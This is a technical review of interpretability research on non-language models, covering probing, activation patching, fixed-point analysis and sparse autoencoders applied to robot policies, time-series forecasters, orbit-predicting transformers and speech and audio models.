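Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, decoded yes-or-no facts from the activations of OpenVLA. They used a version fine-tuned on ten LIBERO tasks and collected five successful episodes of each. In every task, the robot picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate. Simulator code labelled each time step with 224 possible facts about objects, such as whether a bowl is on the plate, and 12 about actions, such as whether the gripper is holding the bowl. For the input embedding and each of the 32 layers, they trained one linear probe to predict the object labels and another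 to predict the action labels. No episode was split between the training and test sets.

Accuracy was above 0.90 at most layers and clearly lower at the input embedding. Lu and colleagues had expected object facts to appear in earlier layers and action facts in later ones, but found no such order. They suspect their data made the task too easy, because only the two bowls changed places between tasks and the destination was always the plate.

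Accuracy can also overstate how well the probes work. The study dropped labels that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames, but did not balance the rest. For a fact that holds in 5% of frames, a probe that always answers "no" is 95% accurate. The study had no shuffled-target or random-network baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.90 accuracy reflects what OpenVLA represents.

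Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, tested whether activations contain information about the future. They predicted the change in the scene rather than the next camera image, because consecutive images are almost the same. In the gripper example, copying the last height would give an R² of 0.99. They averaged OpenVLA's image embedding over patches to get one vector eₜ per time step, and the target was eₜ₊ₖ − eₜ for k of 1, 3, 10 and 30 steps. The data came from 400 LIBERO episodes, split chronologically into training, validation and test sets.

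The best probes reached an R² of 0.09 to 0.18 one step ahead, 0.33 to 0.55 ten steps ahead and 0.52 to 0.67 thirty steps ahead, depending on the group of tasks. The one-step scores are low because noise makes up most of the change over a single step. Of the four layers probed (7, 15, 22 and 30), layer 7 was best for one step, and layers 15 and 22 were best for ten or more.

Two controls support the result. Molinari and colleagues shuffled the targets 100 times for each of 123 probes, and none of the shuffled versions had predictive power. Probes on the image embedding alone did worse than the best probes with access to activations, for every group of tasks and every time span. This advantage was much less consistent in an early checkpoint of OpenVLA, which suggests that it develops during training.

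Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA contains an implicit world model, an internal representation of how the environment changes, but their data support a weaker claim. In recordings of a few tasks done competently, the same scene and instruction usually lead to the same motion, so a probe can predict the change from the robot's usual behavior. A world model would also have to represent what happens when the robot acts differently from the same starting point, and such recordings contain few examples of that.

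### Forecasting models

Synthetic time series allow stricter tests because the experimenter chooses the equation that generates them. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied numbers in such equations, including the slope of a trend, the frequency of an oscillation and the speed at which a series returns to its average. They generated histories of 256 readings from 13 kinds of equation and fitted linear probes to nine pretrained forecasting models, including Chronos-2, TimesFM 3 and Moirai.

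Noise limits how well anyone can estimate a parameter from 256 readings. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the probe with an ideal estimator that is given the type of equation, the noise level and the other settings. Their score is the correlation between the probe's estimates and the true values, divided by the same correlation for the ideal estimator. A score of 1 means the probe did as well as the ideal estimator.

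The full comparison covered seven equations with one parameter each, for a total of 63 combinations of model and parameter. The median score was 0.982, and 42 combinations scored above 0.95. Scores were lowest for the frequency of an oscillation, ranging from 0.49 (TTM-R2) to 0.80 (Chronos-2), and for the strength of seasonal dependence, ranging from 0.63 (Moirai) to 0.93 (Chronos-2 and two versions of TimesFM).

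Probes on the raw readings decoded the slope of a trend almost perfectly, so the models only had to preserve it. They decoded the speed of return to the average only at chance level, but probes on the activations decoded it very well, so the models' processing had made it linearly accessible.

A linear probe cannot recover an oscillation's frequency from the raw input if the oscillation can start at any point in its cycle. The probe gives each reading a fixed weight, but each reading averages to zero over the possible starting points, whatever the frequency, so no choice of weights works. The network must first apply a nonlinear operation, such as multiplying readings together. In seven of the nine models, the frequency score peaked past the midpoint of the network.

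### The transformer that predicted orbits

A probe may be able to decode many quantities from the same activations, but it cannot show which of them the network uses. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* and test how a model generalises instead of probing it. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, with each coordinate sorted into one of 7,000 bins. Its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. If positions had a standard deviation of 10 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), even this score would allow a typical error of 0.1 units, or seven bins.

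Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that uses these quantities in its computations should learn to predict forces from a few examples. They fine-tuned all the model's weights on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly.

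They also fine-tuned it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to summarise its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), doesn't involve distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities recovered the correct law each time.

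They found a similar gap with the board game Othello. A transformer trained on game records mostly proposed legal moves. But when they fine-tuned it on new tasks, it treated identical boards alike no more consistently than a network that hadn't been trained on game records, with scores of 0.703 and 0.708.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, reply that fine-tuning destroys the representation it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment with a frozen network and fitted a linear probe for force to one of its deep layers. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar settings, the probe's estimates correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw input and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning on data in which the star's mass never varied made speed and distance from the star harder to decode,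 but not mass.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that simulated a supernova poorly. With the networks frozen, a probe for internal energy reached a correlation of about 0.2. Full fine-tuning reached 0.71, evidently because the networks learned the new task from scratch.

Given these results, poor force predictions are weaker evidence that the original transformer lacks physics. The results don't show that the transformer uses force to predict orbits. The probe's estimates were off by 24.5% on average, and Internò and colleagues chose the layer by its performance on the same 50 test sets, which favours the probe.

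Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to the binned coordinates. As in Chronos, nothing tells the model which bins are neighbours, and each bin starts with a random vector. In the model that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe on the bins' vectors recovered the coordinate with an R² of only 0.86. Using simple sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

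They then trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that the models would learn to correct small errors. The probe results depended on how many past positions each model could use. Two positions are enough to calculate the next one from Newton's laws, and probes of a model limited to two had an R² of about 0.999 for force and about 0.9 for the shape of the orbit's ellipse. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for force and 0.998 for the ellipse, and the model's forecasts were more accurate.

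Liu and colleagues call the short-context model Newtonian and the long-context model Keplerian, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses. These labels are stronger than the evidence supports, because both quantities were largely decodable from both models.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) later trained binned orbit models with extra physical objectives and again used fine-tuning as the test (*Where Structure Enters a World Model*). Adding the objective of predicting angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, reduced the mean squared error of 128-step forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14 square astronomical units, although the error of the model without extra objectives varied widely between training runs.

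For the force test, each model was fine-tuned on 25 true forces per orbit. The best of nine versions used coordinates relative to the star and an extra objective that linked changes in activations to the planet's movement. It raised the average cosine between predicted and true force directions from 0.34 to 0.54, in a comparison based on one pretraining run. A cosine of 0.54 corresponds to an angle of 57° from the true force, which always points at the star, so this model was also far from Newton's law. To find out whether any of these networks relies on force, researchers would need to intervene to change the decoded force and check whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly.

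### Decodable but unused

Yang and colleagues compared how well a parameter can be decoded from their forecasting models with how much the models use it. To measure use, they built pairs of histories that had the same noise but differed in one parameter, then compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in an ideal forecast. A response of 1 means a change of the right size in the expected direction, 0 means no such change, and a negative value means a change in the opposite direction.

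The median response was 0.46. Among the 42 combinations with a probe score above 0.95, 20 had a response below 0.5, and five responded in the wrong direction. The probe score and the response were far apart for the slope of a linear trend, for example.

| Model | Probe score for slope | Forecast response to slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TimesFM 3 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
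| Toto | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Moirai | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Sundial | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Time-MoE | 1.00 | −0.45 |
| TTM-R2 | 1.00 | −0.69 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 |

A probe can decode the slope of the input series almost perfectly from Timer-XL's activations, yet a steeper input makes the model's forecast less steep. TimesFM 3's forecast responds to the slope by the right amount, but neither a linear nor a nonlinear probe recovers much of the slope from its activations. A low probe score therefore doesn't show that a model fails to represent or use a quantity.

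The gap also appeared when Yang and colleagues added artificial trends to real data, but it varied between series. On the benchmark series ETTh1, the response was negative at every trend strength they tried. When they added strong trends to electricity and weather data, the responses were 0.89 and 0.71.

The later layers of these models could produce the right forecasts. For each combination in the synthetic tests, Yang and colleagues calculated a change to the activation that should produce the correct change in the forecast. When they applied it, the median response was 1.00. Changing the parameter in the input moved the activation in an almost unrelated direction, with a median cosine of 0.028 to the needed change. Of this movement, 99.6% had no immediate effect on the forecast. A high percentage is expected because a forecast of 16 values can depend on only a few of the many directions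 in an activation. A probe can use any direction in which the parameter varies, including directions that don't affect the output.

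## Patching and circuit tracing when the output is not a word

Probes don't show which decoded quantities a network uses, so researchers test this with interventions. In language models, they have combined the results of many small interventions to map circuits. A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads and feed-forward units, that carries out a particular task mostly on its own.

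Suppose a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". The researcher patches activations from the first run into the second, one component at a time, and records how far the answer moves from Rome to Paris. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a finer version called path patching, which intervenes on the connections between components.

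Patching and circuit tracing are easier when the output is a word. When two prompts differ in only one word, every difference between their activations comes from that word. The logit lens shows the layer at which "Paris" becomes the top prediction. Effects can be measured with a single number, the logit difference, which is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Apart from a rescaling step, these scores depend linearly on the final residual stream, which is the sum of what each layer added. A researcher can therefore compute each component's direct contribution to the logit difference and add the contributions up, which doesn't work for changes in probability.

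Continuous signals rarely offer any of this, so researchers have used substitutes.

| Tool for language models | What it needs | Substitutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens | an output vocabulary | feeding an intermediate layer to the model's own decoder |
| Logit difference | two competing words | distance between outputs, change in error, displacement of a path |
| Prompts that differ in one word | interchangeable words | silence, noise, a matched recording, synthetic speech |

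The distance between two outputs is easy to compute but hard to interpret. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) trained SAEs on the feed-forward units of a one-layer version of PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts from patches of 16 readings. Multiplying the ten most active directions by five changed the forecasts by a mean absolute difference that averaged about 0.03, on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Yıldırım calls this change minimal. It is small next to the model's root-mean-square error on weather data, which was 0.38 at the shortest horizon, but we can't tell from it whether the forecast moved up, flattened out or shifted in phase.

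If the right output is known, the change in error is more informative than the change in output alone. In robots and fluid simulators, the effect of an intervention has a physical meaning. Injecting activations over a whole robot episode can displace the arm's path, and adding a concept direction to a fluid model can change the simulated flow.

### Fixed points in recurrent networks

Before transformers, researchers had a way to analyse continuous computation without a vocabulary. Sussillo and Barak (2012) applied it to recurrent networks in *Opening the Black Box*. The internal state x of such a network is a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that changes over time according to a rule ẋ = F(x). Training determines F, which is nonlinear and hard to understand as a whole. Sussillo and Barak looked for states that stay constant under this rule and studied how nearby states change.

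These states are called fixed points and satisfy F(x\*) = 0. To find them, Sussillo and Barak minimised

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²,

half the squared speed, from many starting points along the network's usual trajectories. The next step is linearization. For a small displacement δ from x\*,

F(x\* + δ) = F(x\*) + Jδ + smaller terms,

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of F at x\*. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so the displacement follows δ̇ = Jδ, a linear equation. Its solutions combine independent patterns, one for each eigenvector of J. A pattern with eigenvalue λ changes as e^(λt), so it grows if the real part of λ is positive and dies away if it is negative. The approximation also works at slow points, where F is small but not zero.

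Sussillo and Barak illustrate the search with a system of two variables:

ẋ₁ = (1 − x₁²)x₂ and ẋ₂ = x₁/2 − x₂.

The system has fixed points at (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). At the origin, J has the rows (0, 1) and (½, −1), which gives eigenvalues of 0.37 and −1.37. A displacement along one direction doubles about every 1.9 units of time, while one along the other dies away, which makes the origin a saddle. At the other two fixed points both eigenvalues are −1, so the system returns after any small push. The system settles at one of these two stable states, and the saddle lies on the boundary between the starting points that lead to each.

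The same explanation applies to a network of 1,000 units trained to store three bits. Brief pulses set each bit to +1 or −1, and the network had to hold the values between pulses. The search, started from 600 states, found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Most of the rest were saddles with a single unstable direction, and these controlled the switch from one memory to another. When Sussillo and Barak gradually raised the strength of a pulse from 0 to 1, the network's state passed closer and closer to a saddle and then switched to the new memory.

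Another network, with 200 units, was trained to produce a sine wave at any of 51 frequencies. For each frequency, the network had a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with two unstable directions. The eigenvalues for these directions were a pair of complex numbers. Their imaginary part, which sets the speed of rotation around the fixed point, closely matched the required frequency.

Fixed-point analysis applies only when a network repeatedly updates a state by the same rule. A transformer passes its vectors through layers with different weights, so there is no single update function F whose fixed points would explain a forward pass.

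### The curve circuit

Circuit analysis began with images. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) cites work by Cammarata and colleagues as an inspiration. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata and colleagues studied ten of the curve neurons in InceptionV1, the image classifier that Fel and colleagues later used as a test case. Each neuron's response falls gradually as a curve turns away from its preferred orientation.

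"Curve Detectors" used feature visualization, in place of a vocabulary, to identify what the neurons it studied respond to. The method adjusts an image until a chosen neuron fires as strongly as possible, and for these neurons the result was always a curve. The paper also tested them on artificial curves of varying orientation and radius, so the content of each image was known exactly. Some of these drawings raised a neuron's activation 24 standard deviations above its average. For one neuron, Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activity, and many of the remaining images contained faint curves that the hand labels had missed. The neurons were also sensitive to barely visible changes in a drawn curve, which could move the activation by several standard deviations.

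*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) then explained how the network builds these neurons. Before its cut-off, a neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below, and only a few layers separate the curve neurons from the pixels, so the researchers could trace the weights back to neurons that detect lines and edges. From this, they wrote the weights of a new network by hand, and its curve neurons responded much like the originals over a range of radii and orientations. Rebuilding a mechanism from its description is a stricter test than patching, because a gap in the explanation produces a neuron that doesn't work.

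### Reading a speech encoder through its decoder

Whisper's decoder writes text, so the logit lens works there without changes. Glazer and colleagues found that the probability of the token the decoder eventually chooses stays low until about layer 20 of 32 and then rises sharply. The encoder has no vocabulary, so they introduced the Encoder Lens to read it. This method takes the vectors from an intermediate encoder layer, applies the normalisation that normally follows the last layer, and passes the result straight to the decoder, which turns it into text.

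The experiment used 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. When decoding from layers up to about 22, Whisper mostly wrote nothing or stray punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, it sometimes wrote fluent sentences that began like the recording and then diverged from it. For example, one speaker said "Yes, I need repose" and went on to describe an agitating day, but from layer 26 the decoder wrote "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." From layer 27 onward, the decoder repeated itself on around 60% of the recordings, and correct transcripts appeared only in the last two layers.

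The same test on Qwen2-Audio, a language model with an audio encoder, produced the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" at least once for 390 of the 400 recordings. Glazer and colleagues suspect that the sentence comes from a dataset of emotional speech in the training data. Qwen2-Audio uses Whisper's encoder with its weights frozen, so the two decoders received essentially the same sound representations. The different results must come largely from how each decoder processes vectors unlike those it was trained on. An empty transcript from layer 15 therefore doesn't mean that layer 15 contains no words, and the repetition at layer 30 may be caused by giving the decoder unfamiliar input. The problem is milder in language models, because every layer adds to the same residual stream from which the output is read.

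### Noise and silence as the other input

Glazer and colleagues also used patching to find out why speech recognisers sometimes write a likely word instead of the one spoken. They synthesised 700 sentences in which the speaker says an unexpected word, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 cases and Qwen2-Audio in 251. The researchers then replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a run on white noise.

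In 136 of Whisper's 153 errors, at least one patch made the model write the word that was spoken. Encoder patches did this in 130 cases and decoder patches in 126. Patching also corrected 176 of Qwen2-Audio's 251 errors, with encoder patches working in 171 cases and decoder patches in 147. Glazer and colleagues conclude that expectations about meaning already influence the encoder, which many had assumed to deal only with sound. Probes of the last encoder layer support this, distinguishing pairs of categories such as fruit and clothing with 85.6% accuracy on average.

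The patching results are less specific. At least 120 of Whisper's errors could be corrected by patching either the encoder or the decoder, so they don't show which of the two holds the bias. An error also counted as corrected if patching any one of many components fixed it. The model was already close to outputting the other, similar word, so a disturbance in many places might be enough to change its output. It would be useful to compare how often the same patches spoil words that the model had right.

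A narrower experiment examined loops, in which Whisper repeats the same phrase over and over. For 102 recordings prone to this, Glazer and colleagues replaced decoder activations with those from a recording that caused no loop, or set them to zero. Only cross-attention mattered, through which the decoder takes in information from the encoder. Patching it in layer 23 resolved 76% of the cases, and layer 18 resolved another 13%. Targeting just one of the 640 cross-attention heads, in layer 18, reduced repetition by 78.1%. This head is a practical place to break a loop, but the loop may start elsewhere, because interrupting a cycle at any point stops it.

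Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, chose silence instead of noise. They studied models that take in a recording and a written question, such as whether the speaker is male or female. The prompt ends with "The speaker's gender is", so the next token is the answer. The clean run uses the recording, and the corrupted run uses silence of the same length. After patching clean activations into the corrupted run, the researchers calculate the recovery rate

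RR = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted),

where P is the probability of the correct answer. If P is 0.9 with the recording, 0.5 with silence and 0.8 after patching, the recovery rate is 0.75.

They first patched all the text positions at one layer and left the audio positions silent. A high recovery rate means that the needed information has already moved from the sound into the text positions by that layer. In two DeSTA models, the rate rose gradually and levelled off after layer 15. In two Qwen models, it barely changed in the early layers, then rose abruptly somewhere between layers 18 and 31. In Voxtral, it rose early, at least for emotion and gender.

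They also patched single positions. The last position before the answer had the largest effect, and the positions of the answer options, such as "male, female", had a smaller effect in the middle layers for some models and attributes. Chen and colleagues describe the last position as a bottleneck where the network retrieves information from the audio. Part of this result follows from how transformers work. The model computes the answer from the last position, so restoring that position at the last layer must restore the answer. The depth at which recovery begins is more informative because the architecture doesn't determine it.

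Replacing a recording with silence keeps the number of audio positions the same. Chen and colleagues argue that silence is neutral and carries no information about the attributes they test. But it removes the words, the background and the speaker together, so a patch that restores the answer may restore much more than the speaker's gender. Whisper can also output sentences for recordings that contain no speech, which suggests that a model may treat silence as more than missing information.

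### When text and sound disagree

With synthetic speech, researchers can again compare inputs that differ by one word. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of spoken sentences such as "Closed stations are shown in normal font" and "Open stations are shown in normal font". They gave a model one version as sound and the other as text, and asked which kind of station the sentence mentioned. Because the two answers were labelled A and B, they could also use the logit difference.

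Qwen2-Audio followed the text in about 70% of cases when the text came last, and in 47% to 50% when the sound came last. Ultravox, another audio language model, followed the text in 56% to 66% whatever the order. To find the components involved, Cho and colleagues needed a shortcut, because patching every unit separately would take too long. For a component v they calculated

S(v) = (a_clean − a_cf) · ḡ,

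where a_clean and a_cf are its activations for the original and altered sentence, and ḡ is the average gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation at five points between the two inputs. This estimates the effect of patching v from a few passes through the network. The highest-scoring components formed one circuit for text and one for sound.

They then replaced the activations of each circuit with average values at the positions where its input arrives.

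| Share of answers that follow the sound | Qwen2-Audio, adjectives | Qwen2-Audio, negation | Ultravox, adjectives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Text circuit removed | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Sound circuit removed | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Both removed | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

The first row of changes shows that information from the sound survives inside the model even when the answer follows the text. Cho and colleagues say that the text circuit actively suppresses the sound, but their data don't separate suppression from competition. The model has to choose between two answers, so removing the evidence for one would favour the other even if the two never interacted before the final scores. On the negation sentences, removing Qwen2-Audio's sound circuit slightly increased the share of answers that followed the sound, which is an exception to their account.

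One remedy is back-patching, which copies the activations at the audio positions from a late layer into an earlier one and lets the model continue from there. Averaged over eight languages, this raised the share of answers that followed the sound from 0.30 to 0.46 in Qwen2-Audio and from 0.41 to 0.48 in Ultravox. An unbiased model would follow each source in half of its answers, so back-patching removed most of the bias, but it didn't make the models better at identifying the more reliable source.

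### Tone of voice

The best substitute for a pair of prompts may be two real recordings in which the same speaker says the same words differently. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) used such recordings to study intonation (question or statement) and emotion in four audio language models: Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-multimodal, Audio-Flamingo-3 and DeSTA2.5. They wanted to know whether models answer wrongly because they lose the tone of voice while taking in the audio, misread it, or represent it correctly but don't use it enough.

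Linear probes tested what information reached the language model from the audio encoder. In three of the models, the vectors passed between them contained both intonation and emotion. Phi-4's vectors preserved intonation but lost much of the emotion. For the next stage, Peng and Nuchged applied the logit lens at the answer position and measured how well it separated the classes, using the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In eight of the 11 combinations of model and dataset, the best layer scored between 0.81 and 1.00. The 11 exclude a case where the test recordings had been in the training data.

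To measure how much of this reached the answer, they also gave each model the transcript alone, and the transcript with the tone described in words. They then calculated

share used = (R_audio − R_text) / (R_cue − R_text),

where R is the share of cases of the target class that the model identifies. If a model finds 20% of questions from the transcript, 80% when told about the intonation and 40% from the sound, it has used a third of the available range. On intonation, three models used 30% to 36%. DeSTA2.5 used none, because it answered "statement" for every recording, although a linear probe on its activations separated the two classes perfectly. On emotion the range was wider. Audio-Flamingo-3 reached 92% on one set of acted recordings and 43% on another. Peng and Nuchged classify seven of the 11 combinations as cases of underuse.

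They then intervened at the layer where the logit lens worked best. First they steered the model along the difference between the two classes' average activations, changing activations only at the answer position. The odds of the corresponding answer rose in all 18 combinations of model and contrast. In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding twice the difference between the averages for angry and neutral speech raised the share of angry recordings that the model called angry from 37% to 100%.

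Patching with a matched recording avoids such exaggerated changes. Peng and Nuchged replaced the activation at the answer position with the one from a recording of the opposite class. On one emotion dataset, all 16 shifts went in the predicted direction. They changed the odds of the answer by a factor of at most 1.8 in Phi-4 and roughly 27 to 180 in Audio-Flamingo-3 and DeSTA2.5. Adjusting 33 to 102 SAE features also brought out the suppressed answer in 17 of the 18 combinations. On acted emotion, some of these features correlated with the loudness of the voice (0.51 to 0.73 in two models), while the intonation features correlated only weakly with the slope of the pitch.

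These interventions confirm that the activation affects the answer, but that is less surprising when the layer is so close to the output. For DeSTA2.5 on the second emotion dataset, the best layer was the last of 32, where the logit lens reads nearly the same scores that decide the answer. An AUC measures only whether questions score higher than statements. Suppose the log-odds of "question" are −2 for questions and −4 for statements. The AUC is then perfect, yet the model always answers "statement". On this reading, the model takes the tone into account but starts with too strong a preference for one answer. That would also explain why, as Peng and Nuchged report, a push large enough to make the model label every angry recording as angry also makes it label some neutral ones as angry.

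### Patching forecasters and classifiers

Time series have no natural equivalent of a matched recording, and studies have chosen reference inputs in different ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification* (Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2025) trained a small transformer to identify which of nine speakers was speaking in recordings of Japanese vowels. The model had three layers with eight attention heads each and classified 97.57% of the test recordings correctly. The study used two recordings of the same speaker, one in which the model recognised the speaker with full confidence and one in which it gave the right answer a probability of only 0.107.

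Copying the attention outputs of the whole first layer from the good run into the bad one raised this probability by 0.89. Patching any one of five heads in that layer raised it to at least 0.78, which was enough to correct the answer. For one of these heads, Kalnāre and colleagues also patched the 25 time steps separately. The effects added up to 0.43, compared with 0.68 for patching the whole head. They attribute the difference to interactions between time steps.

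Measuring effects as changes in probability could by itself produce this gap. Moving the probability from 0.107 to 0.787 takes a change of 3.4 in the log-odds. If each of the 25 time steps contributed an equal share of that change and they didn't interact, patching each one alone would raise the probability by about 0.014. These increases would add up to only 0.35, compared with the full increase of 0.68. A given change in log-odds moves the probability less near 0.1 than near 0.5, which is one reason studies of language models prefer the logit difference. A classifier also has class scores, so the logit difference would have been available here too.

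For pretrained forecasters, *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) gives a better example of controls. The study generated series from known rules, patched activations from one series into the forecast of another, and measured the change in a scaled forecast error. It compared matched donor series with opposite, random and shuffled ones. In TimesFM 2.5 it replaced the output of the sixth block at the last three positions, and in Chronos-2 it replaced the positions that cover the last 96 readings. These are the errors in the set of tests that the study calls recovery:

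| Donor | TimesFM 2.5 | Chronos-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No patch | 0.258 | 0.211 |
| Matched | 0.237 | 0.198 |
| Shuffled | 0.251 | 0.205 |
| Opposite | 0.292 | 0.204 |
| Random | 0.295 | 0.210 |

In TimesFM 2.5, the matched donor reduced the error by 8% and the opposite donor increased it by 13%, as expected if the patched activations carry information about the rule. In Chronos-2, even the opposite donor reduced the error, by half as much as the matched one, so about half of the improvement did not depend on having the right donor. In a second set of tests, called transfer, the matched donor helped TimesFM 2.5 by a similar amount and made no difference to Chronos-2. Without the controls, the recovery result for Chronos-2 would have looked like clear evidence that patching had transferred the rule.

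In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, Kim and Kim (2026) traced which components compute properties such as the variance of the readings in a patch. Variance depends on the squares of the readings, and PatchTST turns each patch into a vector with a linear map, so a linear probe can't properly recover variance from that vector. After the first layer, probe accuracy on three properties of this type was an average of 26.7 percentage points higher. The gain from the feed-forward part was 3.2 times the gain from attention. A PatchTST model trained without attention performed within a few percent of the full model at forecasting.

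How much attention and the feed-forward part each contribute to these properties depends on how the signal is divided into positions. With one reading per position, there is no variance within a position and the feed-forward part contributed almost nothing, but it contributed again when each position held two readings. In iTransformer, where a whole series fills one position, most of the contribution came from attention. A mechanism found in one forecaster may therefore be absent from another that divides the same data differently. Kim and Kim used patching and removal to test whether the models rely on whole components, and they say that these tests do not establish that the models use the individual properties.

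### How complete the circuits are

Nobody appears to have published a complete circuit, from incoming signal to output, for a large speech model, a pretrained forecaster or a robot policy. The closest thing to a full account of a continuous computation is still the analysis of the network with three bits of memory. That analysis covers the network's states but not which weights create its fixed points, and two of the 26 fixed points had no obvious use.

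In audio language models, the circuits are large and approximate. Cho and colleagues tested theirs by keeping the selected components unchanged and replacing the activations of all the others with those from the altered sentence. They chose the smallest circuit that scored above 0.8 for faithfulness, a normalised measure of how much of the original performance remains. It contained 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox. Even 10% of a model with eight billion parameters contains tens of thousands of units, and nobody has described what each one does. At equal size, the circuits for sound were generally less faithful than those for text, which suggests that the models spread sound processing over more components.

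The circuits do show where sound and text come together. In Qwen2-Audio, the two circuits shared almost no components at the positions that hold the sentence. They overlapped heavily at the positions of the question and the answer, where Cho and colleagues could swap the parts of one circuit for those of the other with little loss. From that point on, methods made for language models are working on something close to language. The circuits explain least about the part before the overlap, which is specific to sound.

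Kalnāre and colleagues drew causal graphs from time steps through attention heads to the answer, but each graph describes one pair of recordings, and they repeated the analysis on only one other pair. The curve circuit has passed a stricter test, in which its discoverers rebuilt it by hand. It runs only from the pixels to ten neurons, so it does not explain how later layers use curves to recognise an object. Even within that range, the circuit was incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports additional curve detectors that were later found with SAEs.

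## Feature dictionaries for sound and time series

The directions an SAE finds come without names. With a text model, a researcher can name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. A dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, so language models now do most of this reading. A model writes a description of each feature, and researchers test whether the description predicts where the feature is active.

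Sound and sensor readings are harder to label. A single 20-millisecond frame is too short for a listener to recognise, and a temperature record makes sense only when plotted. Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* that audio generators usually work on compressed codes whose entries have no obvious meaning. They add that models that describe sound in words are not yet reliable enough to label features automatically.

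Paek and colleagues solve this by matching features to measured quantities. They trained SAEs on the compressed codes of the music generator DiffRhythm and of EnCodec and WavTokenizer, two neural audio codecs (networks that compress sound and rebuild it). They used standard software to measure the pitch, loudness and brightness of about 31 hours of singing, chorales, drums, guitar and piano. Brightness, the average frequency weighted by strength, was a simple stand-in for timbre. They sorted pitch into 66 bins and the other two quantities into 20 bins each, then trained a linear classifier to predict the bin from the SAE features. Each feature's label is therefore its set of classifier weights, not a phrase. If feature j has strength fⱼ and the classifier gives it weight Wₖⱼ for note k, its contribution to that note is Wₖⱼfⱼ.

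The classifiers chose the right pitch bin 75% to 87% of the time. For loudness, accuracy was 56% to 63% with EnCodec and 17% to 49% with the other two. For timbre, it was 17% to 46%. Random guessing among 20 equally common bins would be right 5% of the time. The scores count a neighbouring bin as wrong, so they may understate how well the features represent loudness. Paek and colleagues did not fit the same classifiers to the codes before the SAE, so it isn't clear whether the SAE made any of these quantities easier to predict.

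The classifier's weights can also be used to change a sound. Adding the weights for the note C5 to the features of a recorded chord moved its pitch towards C5 and left loudness and timbre largely unchanged. Paek and colleagues then followed DiffRhythm as it turned noise into music in 32 steps, averaging over 500 prompts. Pitch settled at around step 21, followed by timbre, while loudness was still changing at the end. The results for early steps are less certain because the SAE learned its features from finished audio, not from the noisy audio at those steps.

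### What speech features respond to

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper and of HuBERT, a speech model that learns by predicting masked stretches of sound. Their main analysis used the small version of Whisper and the base version of HuBERT, which both have 12 encoder layers and activations of 768 numbers. Each dictionary had 6,144 features, with an average of 50 active per frame. The training data was almost 2,800 hours of audio, about 45% music, 40% speech and 15% other sounds.

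They used several methods to work out what the features represent. Where recordings came with labels, they looked for single features that separated one label from the rest. They found features for laughter, sighing, sneezing and whispering, but no reliable ones for breathing or animal sounds. For other features, they averaged the one-second spectrograms around the moments of strongest activation. In HuBERT, this revealed one feature that responds when speech begins and another that responds when it ends.

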